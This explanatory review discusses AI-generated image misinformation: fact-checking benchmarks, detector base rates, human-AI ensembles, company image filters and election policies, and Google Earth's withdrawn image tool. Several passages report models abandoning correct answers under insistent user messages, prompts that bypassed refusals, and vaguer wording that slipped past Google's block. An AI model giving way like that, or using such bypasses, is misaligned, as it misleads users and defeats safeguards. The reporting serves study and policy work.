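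*Drifting Away from Truth*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, presents DriftBench, a test of how well checking systems work when AI rewrites the text or redraws the picture. Its 16,000 items include genuine news and false stories in several versions. Six checking systems lost an average of 14.8% on F1. This score combines the share of items of a given kind that a system finds with how often it is right when it identifies an item as that kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 88.3% with original photographs to 72.4% with redrawn ones. GPT-4o-mini recognised 75.6% of genuine stories with their original photographs but 35.7% with redrawn ones.

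Some of that drop may reflect reasonable suspicion of synthetic pictures. DriftBench counts a true story with a redrawn picture as real, but presenting a synthetic picture as a photograph of a true event is itself misleading. A checker that rejects such an item is scored as wrong, even though the rejection arguably helps the reader.

The results on planted evidence don't have this problem. Li and colleagues added fabricated material to the systems' search results. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 44.6%, and that of LEMMA, a system designed to search for evidence, fell from 68.9% to 41.9%. SNIFFER, another specialised system, lost only 3.2 points. Outside the laboratory, a deceiver would first have to get the fabricated pages into the search results. The systems also tended to accept stories whose picture and text were both AI-generated, because the two matched so well. *The Coherence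 Trap* raised the same concern about detectors that look for mismatches.

*VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on a set of news articles with images, 31,339 in all. The best model, a version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images, was right 74.8% of the time. The main difficulty with the set is its labels, which GPT-4o originally supplied and 22 experts reviewed. They mark 57.1% of the articles as likely disinformation, so a system that answered "likely" every time would be right that often. The sources include the Financial Times, CNN and The New York Times, and it seems improbable that most articles from such outlets set out to deceive. A high score may therefore partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o about slanted or emotional writing.

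All three benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current systems would probably score higher. The newer evidence comes from less controlled tests, including those by Full Fact and the Brennan Center, which still found serious errors in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports another such test, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. That figure doesn't measure how well chatbots check images.

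### Persuasive text and fluent explanations

A caption can mislead an AI model that checks it, as well as the reader. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, chose 920 multiple-choice questions about pictures that all 11 of their models answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

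Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers, GPT-4o kept 69.9% and GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the misleading messages, which may have helped it resist them. GPT-4o resisted arguments and claims of expertise well, but its accuracy dropped to 26.4% when the message simply insisted on the wrong answer. This looks more like giving way to the user than misreading the picture. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. Lyu and colleagues' work suggests that reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard, since a false sentence inserted into a model's reasoning also misled it.

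Images can influence models as well as people. Plebe and colleagues showed four models political news that PolitiFact had checked and asked whether they would reshare it. Adding an image increased resharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant to false news with images. The researchers used prompts that bypassed the models' usual refusals and had the models play people with various personalities, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would behave when asked to verify a post. It is more relevant to automated accounts and to systems that choose which posts to promote.

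A wrong verdict is more dangerous when it comes with a convincing explanation. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT said a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was from Tel Aviv, and gave an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street. A reader would naturally take such details as signs of careful research. Li and colleagues found that reasoning-focused models gave explanations of consistent quality on DriftBench even though their accuracy fell short. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, explanations made deceptive verdicts more convincing, which suggests that many readers would accept such explanations. The useful part of an explanation is what the reader can check independently, such as a link to an earlier copy of the picture.

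### What a flagged image is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when synthetic images are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images on a platform are synthetic. A detector catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It flags 18 of the 20 synthetic images and 49 of the 980 real ones, a total of 67. The chance that a flagged image is synthetic is

$$P(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980} = \frac{18}{67} \approx 27\%$$

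The detector still helps reviewers a great deal, because they have to examine only 67 images instead of 1,000. But nearly three out of four of those images will turn out to be genuine. If each check takes 20 minutes, the 67 images will take about 22 hours. At the same rates, a platform with a million uploads a day would have 67,000 flagged images a day, and checking them would fill nearly 2,800 eight-hour shifts.

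Reviewers can't make up for this by glancing at the flagged images. If they were as accurate as the public in the 50,000-person test, and their mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, they would reject about 14 of the 18 synthetic images but also about 13 of the 49 real ones, so almost half of the images they rejected would be real. Without the detector, they would flag about 270 of the 1,000 images, of which only 15 would be synthetic.

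Cutting false alarms helps most. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of real images, it would produce about 23 flags, 79% of them correct. Some flagged images would still be harmless illustrations, and the detector would miss an old photograph with a false caption. A platform might therefore send reviewers posts that are spreading quickly and make consequential claims, whether or not the detector has flagged the picture.

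### Combining people and detectors

The best case for using both people and AI models comes from a study of deepfake videos. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors on two sets of videos. One set of 1,000 videos came from a standard benchmark with clear views of faces. The other contained phone recordings of people doing ordinary things at home. Half of the videos in each set had swapped faces.

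| Who judged | Benchmark videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person (average) | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One AI detector (average) | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| A group of people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| A group of detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both groups together | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from combining several people's answers. On average, only six people rated each video, yet the group's accuracy was more than 14 points above an individual's. Adding the detectors raised accuracy by another 5 points on the benchmark videos but did not raise it on the home videos, which are more like ordinary social media footage.

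People and detectors made different mistakes. People tended to accept fakes, and detectors tended to reject real videos. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake) and averaged the two groups' scores:

$$p_{\text{both}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{people}} + p_{\text{AI}})$$

An answer counted as a catastrophic failure if it was more than 0.7 away from the truth. Individuals made such errors on 17% to 19% of videos, and the combined groups made none. Averaging partly explains this, because the combined score can be wrong by more than 0.7 only if both groups are wrong by more than 0.4. A combined system is therefore better at signalling doubt, so an editor would know to check the source before publishing.

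The combination also worked without asking people to overrule a machine, because the researchers merged the two sets of answers afterwards. Reviewers who see a detector's verdict first may just follow it, which psychologists call automation bias. That would reduce the benefit of combining two different kinds of judgment. Organisations can lower this risk by recording the person's judgment before showing them the detector's verdict.

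Still images may need a different balance between human and AI review. *Is this real?* found that people beat an algorithm on videos but struggled with images, where they tended to accept fakes, while algorithms did better on images than on videos. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's image detector was more than 95% accurate on both real and AI-generated images. That is far above the quiz players' score, though the two figures may come from different images. The results on home videos also show how far a detector's accuracy can fall when the material changes.

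### Review before release

Researchers have recommended human review of a model's output before release, but it remains untested as a safeguard against misinformation. Bai and colleagues propose human oversight for high-stakes uses. In their review of image generators, Wu and colleagues recommend authenticated source records, confirmation through an independent channel, and more careful review when the stakes are higher, before anyone acts on an image. Neither team tested these measures. The detection studies don't test them either, because they measure judgments about images on a screen rather than how much misinformation a reviewing organisation lets through.

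A reviewer who works for an image generator sees a picture before anyone has posted it, and so has to guess its purpose. The company's filters have the same limitation. Companies could also review only a small selection of images, because spending 30 seconds on each of a million would take more than 8,300 hours.

An editor or official who later receives the picture has the caption and can check the claim. Wu and colleagues give the example of an accounting team that receives a screenshot as proof of payment. The team can look up the transaction in its own records instead of judging the screenshot. For a supposed disaster photograph, the researchers suggest establishing the location and asking local sources before acting.

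A newsroom or platform could test such a rule by randomly assigning each incoming post to its usual procedure, to a visual inspection, or to a check of the claim. Investigators would later establish which posts were misleading. They could then compare how many of these each procedure let through, how many accurate posts it held back, and how long it took. They would need to report results for breaking news separately, because records and witnesses are hardest to find in the first hour, when a delay also does the most harm.

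## Limits on what models will make and who can use them

Reviewers can check a picture only after someone has made it, but companies can act earlier by restricting what a model will make, who may use it, or whether to release it to the public at all. They use four kinds of restriction, each of which also limits what people can do for honest purposes.

| Restriction | When it takes effect | What an honest user may lose |
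|---|---|---|
| Refusing certain requests | After the user asks, before a picture appears | A satirist can't get a realistic picture of a politician in an absurd scene |
| Leaving out a feature | When the company designs the product | A teacher can't upload a portrait and place the person in a historical scene |
| Limiting access | At sign-up or payment | A freelance journalist without an invitation or subscription can't test the tool |
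| Withholding or withdrawing the product | Before or after launch, for everyone | Everyone loses the harmless uses along with the harmful ones |

### Refusing a request

In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes three checks. A language model checks the request against company policy before the image generator receives it. A safety model then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, because a photograph of a polling station and the words "add a fire" might each seem harmless alone. The safety model also inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

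OpenAI tested the whole system with political requests it had written to elicit images that its rules forbid. The two versions of the newer model showed a forbidden image in one (0.35%) and two (0.71%) of 282 cases, compared with three (1.06%) for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that these differences aren't statistically significant, so they are not evidence that the newer model is safer. Even the lowest of these rates is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

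For these figures, OpenAI counted only breaches of its own policy, as judged by an automated grader. A convincing fake that the policy permits would count as a safe result, which could explain the apparent conflict with NewsGuard's 80% failure rate for an OpenAI generator.

The earlier card, for ChatGPT Images 2.0, compares fast and slow modes on a larger scale than the Brennan Center's single memo. OpenAI gave both modes the same 3,112 adversarial requests, covering all kinds of forbidden content, and repeated many of them in the slower "thinking" mode. Before any filtering, the fast mode produced a forbidden image 22.0% of the time and the thinking mode 6.7%. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures.

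The filters then caught 96.1% of the fast mode's forbidden images but only 87.5% of the thinking mode's. After filtering, about 0.9% of attempts succeeded in the fast mode and 0.8% in the thinking mode. Reasoning made the model less likely to generate forbidden images, but with the filters on, it made almost no difference to what users could get.

OpenAI's cards report how many harmful images got through, but not how many harmless requests the filters refused, which could be a large number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in a million were deceptive, that would be 4,000 deceptive images a week. If the filters wrongly stopped one harmless image for every thousand created, they would stop 4 million a week.

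These limits probably affect satirists more than most users. The Express Tribune (2026) describes AI video as a natural medium for political satire because people like to watch and share it. But OpenAI lists both religious satire and compromising fakes of real people among the things its image safeguards should protect against, so the same filter could block a cartoonist who mocks a televangelist and someone forging a scandal.

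### Real people, paid plans and invitations

A ban on images of real people is easier to enforce than a ban on deceptive images, because a filter only has to recognise a name or a face. In 2024, OpenAI set its DALL·E image generator to decline all requests for images of real people, including political candidates. The rule also blocked satirical images of named politicians. OpenAI later allowed images of public figures who hadn't opted out.

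A late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids using someone's photorealistic likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That condition makes the rule fairer to satirists but much harder to apply, because a filter can't detect how somebody will present the picture.

Some limits don't require a judgment about purpose. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a launch by limited invitation, with restrictions on uploading videos or any image of a realistic person. The upload limit makes it harder to animate a private person's photograph, but it doesn't prevent a false report with no identifiable person in it, such as the flooded street blamed on a dam failure.

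Payment is a weaker barrier. According to itmania.ro, ChatGPT Images 2.0 was available on every plan, but image generation with thinking required a paid one. A subscription might deter someone who wants to make one joke, but not a campaign with an advertising budget. Payment also leaves a record that could help investigators but could also expose satirists who need to stay anonymous.

Companies could also give trusted users more freedom. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a programme that gives verified people access to its strongest models for cyber defence. Its election plan includes no similar scheme for images. Such a scheme could let a newsroom make realistic fakes to show its readers, but OpenAI would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

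### Company plans for the 2026 midterms

In March 2026, US senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies recommending measures against deceptive election content. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) shows that by June, the companies' public answers differed greatly in detail. Anthropic needed no image policy because it doesn't offer an image generator.

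OpenAI had the most explicit rules. It prohibits election interference, efforts to discourage voting, and mass-produced messages for or against a candidate. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to draft speeches and internal memos but not to create fake endorsements, fake voter letters or "deceptive synthetic media". A forged government memo would count as deceptive synthetic media. OpenAI announced its cartoon rule on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, and added that using a cartoon to interfere with an election would still break its policies.

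Google's elections page covers watermarks, advertising and YouTube. According to Bernard, it doesn't discuss how Google would stop people from making deceptive images with Gemini or Nano Banana. YouTube gives politicians a tool for finding copies of their likeness, which helps only once a fake is online. Google does refuse some requests, so it has some safeguards, but the omission means that voters and researchers couldn't check its behaviour against a published election promise.

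xAI, the developer of Grok, had no clear election policy at all in June. Its problems with real people's likenesses were also the most serious. Wu and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling by Canada's privacy commissioner that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner's report cites news estimates of about 1.8 million such images after 29 December 2025, and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January. The commissioner declined to settle on an exact total. Both companies promised quarterly reports and yearly independent audits, but the commissioner reserved judgment on whether these would work.

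Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and forbids the "creation or promotion of disinformation" in their acceptable use policy. The ban gives Meta grounds to object to misuse, but it can't stop people from misusing models they run on their own computers. Bernard found nothing in Meta's midterm statement about safeguards for Llama or for its chatbot, Meta AI.

### The Google Earth image generator

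On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its free atlas of satellite and aerial photographs. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026), a product manager for Google Earth, invited users to zoom in on a place and describe whatever they wanted to see there. Horowitz suggested that teachers could show a class Pompeii before the eruption and that architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops.

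According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, users of Google Earth's image tool could save pictures only inside their own Google Earth projects and couldn't download them. Every picture had a visible and an invisible watermark, and Google said it blocked harmful topics. But BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that the tool went live worldwide without a waiting list, vetting or a paid tier.

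The limits failed within hours. Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, made pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," van Ess told Brumfiel (2026) in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*. Brumfiel's colleagues at NPR easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Kharg Island, site of an important Iranian oil terminal. BBC Verify found that slightly vaguer wording got past the block on harmful topics. The ban on downloads achieved little because anyone could take a screenshot.

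On Friday, Google withdrew its satellite image editor "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". It said professionals had found good uses for the tool, but people were sharing screenshots that seemed to violate its policies. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes the company's defence that the generated images had watermarks and never appeared on the map other users see.

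The best-known pictures were demonstrations by researchers and journalists who said openly that the pictures were fake. Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026) reports that other users also began making fake images of disasters and military sites, but the coverage doesn't show that any of these deceived the public. Google therefore acted on evidence of what the tool could do, which was reasonable after one day because waiting for proof of harm would have meant letting someone be harmed first.

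Meta had also removed an image-generation feature earlier that month, less than a week after launching it, according to the 凤凰网 report *能无限制生成“灾难”图片，谷歌地球AI生图功能上线不到一天就下架* (2026). The feature, in Meta's Muse Image, let people generate pictures from the photographs in any adult's public Instagram account unless the owner had opted out.

### Why the setting mattered

People who check photographs use Google Earth as a reference. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie's *How to plant a nuclear plant in Iran* (2026), van Ess explains that verifiers look for differences between a disputed picture and one that everybody accepts as real. An image generator inside Google Earth can make fakes that match the reference in every respect except the false detail.

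The real map didn't change, so anyone who doubted a screenshot could look up the same place on Google Earth. This works well for a nuclear plant, which would have taken years to build, but badly for news. Google Earth's images are often old, so the absence of a crater can't disprove a bombing that supposedly happened yesterday.

The Google Earth setting may also have made the fakes more believable. Van Ess told BBC Verify that a fake made in Google Earth "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on". That is plausible, given the high credibility ratings for AI images that imitate trusted formats, but nobody has tested it on Google Earth. An experiment could show people the same false aerial picture with and without the Google Earth frame.

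The tool may also have damaged trust in real satellite pictures, and removing it won't make people forget that fakes are easy to make. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public images, told Brumfiel that governments would now be more likely to call genuine satellite images fake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) makes the same argument. Its author, who monitors nuclear weapons sites from such pictures, used the tool to put a false Russian missile silo beside a real one.

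The Federation also objects that casual viewers won't follow Google's advice to check a doubtful image for a watermark with Gemini or Google Lens. Google could have relied less on viewers by offering only drawings at launch, as OpenAI later did for scenes of election fraud. A class can learn about Pompeii from an image that looks like a painting, and a planner can explain a new park with a sketch. Architects who want photorealistic renderings would have lost more, but Google could have given them access after checking who they were.

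### Displacement to other tools

Withdrawing the tool made forgery less convenient but did not prevent it, because Google continued to offer the underlying model elsewhere. Brumfiel describes fake images of a damaged US base in Bahrain that seem to have combined Google Earth pictures with Google AI months before the launch. Real images later showed different damage to the base. Van Ess, quoted in The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026), says that before the launch a forger needed "a screenshot, a second browser tab and a little patience". Forgers needed the same things after the withdrawal.

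When a blocked user succeeds with another tool, the restriction has displaced the fake rather than prevented it. Let $s$ be the share of all fakes of some kind that one service makes, $b$ the share of those that it starts to block, and $d$ the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere. The total then falls by

$$s \times b \times (1 - d)$$

Suppose one service makes 400 of every 1,000 fakes, then begins to block half of them. If users make 60% of those 200 blocked fakes with other tools, only 80 disappear. The total falls by 8%, although the service could truthfully announce that it had cut its own output of fakes by half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

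Displacement can also make the remaining fakes harder to trace. Suppose the restricted service watermarks everything it makes and the other tools add no watermarks. The restriction then raises the number of fakes without a watermark from 600 to 720, because the 120 displaced fakes now come from the other tools. A company that watermarks its output may therefore lose some of the benefit if it also restricts its service.

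The result improves if many services act together. If services responsible for 90% of the fakes each blocked half of theirs, users would have fewer alternatives, and perhaps only 30% of the blocked attempts would succeed elsewhere. The total would then fall by 31.5% ($0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7$). How much cooperation can achieve depends heavily on models that no company controls once they are public.

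### Open weights

Qwen-Image 2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can be run privately, for example. Wu and colleagues point out that only the licence, the cost of the hardware and the law then restrain the user.

Licences mostly restrain people who have something to lose, such as newspaper publishers. Alibaba released Qwen-Image 2.1 under a research licence, and the developer of Ideogram 4.0, another open-weight generator, restricts its weights to non-commercial use. An anonymous forger could ignore these terms, and Alibaba would struggle to find out who had broken them.

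Releasing a model's weights is also hard to undo. Google could switch off its Google Earth tool for everyone in a day, but Alibaba can't recall downloaded copies of Qwen-Image 2.1. An open-weight developer therefore has to make its main safety decisions before release. It could, for example, remove pictures of politicians from the training data, but Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts reference images, so a user could still supply a politician's face.

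Alibaba offers a newer model, Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, only as a hosted service, so it keeps control of the model. This limits the damage if forgers need the best available model, but they may not need it to fake a picture of a flooded street, since viewers don't inspect every image closely. Open weights also benefit honest users, such as journalists who need privacy when working with sensitive pictures and satirists whose requests a hosted service would refuse.

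### How to measure a restriction's effect

No published study appears to have measured how many fakes were circulating before and after a company introduced a restriction. Repeated red-team tests, such as the Brennan Center's October rerun, measure whether a tool complies but can't show what blocked users did next. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting can't establish how common misuse of current models is, so there is no reliable baseline either.

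OpenAI's cartoon rule would have been a good opportunity, because it began on a known date and covered only some subjects. Researchers could have counted fakes about election interference, whatever tool made them, and compared them with other political fakes. The comparison matters because all election fakes probably become more common as the vote approaches. If interference fakes fell from 100 to 90 a week while the others rose from 100 to 130, the estimated effect would be

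$$(90 - 100) - (130 - 100) = -40$$

or 40 fewer fakes a week than expected. A count limited to images with OpenAI's watermark would miss every forger who had switched tools and make the rule look more effective than it was.

### Casual and determined users

The case for restrictions rests largely on their effect on casual users. Someone who wants to amuse friends with a picture of a politician will often give up after a refusal and is unlikely to install an open-weight model for one joke. Godin similarly expected Google Earth's one-click tool to increase the number of fakes because it "streamlined" work that was already possible. Pictures that people post as jokes can also spread widely, as the one of Trump kissing an aide did.

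A determined forger, such as a government or a well-funded campaign, can try several services, reword its requests or run its own model. It may not need an image generator at all. DW reports that Russia faked satellite images after the downing of a Malaysian airliner in 2014, long before image generators were available. If such groups make few of the fakes but reach most of the audience, counting fakes will overstate what a restriction achieves. Suppose casual users make 900 of 1,000 fakes, but their fakes get only 20% of the views. Stopping a third of the casual fakes would remove 30% of all fakes but less than 7% of the views.

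Delay can matter even when a forger eventually succeeds. After an event like the Minneapolis shootings, a refusal that delays a forger by two hours might let official details appear before the fake does. The refusal would have no effect on a group that had prepared its pictures the week before.
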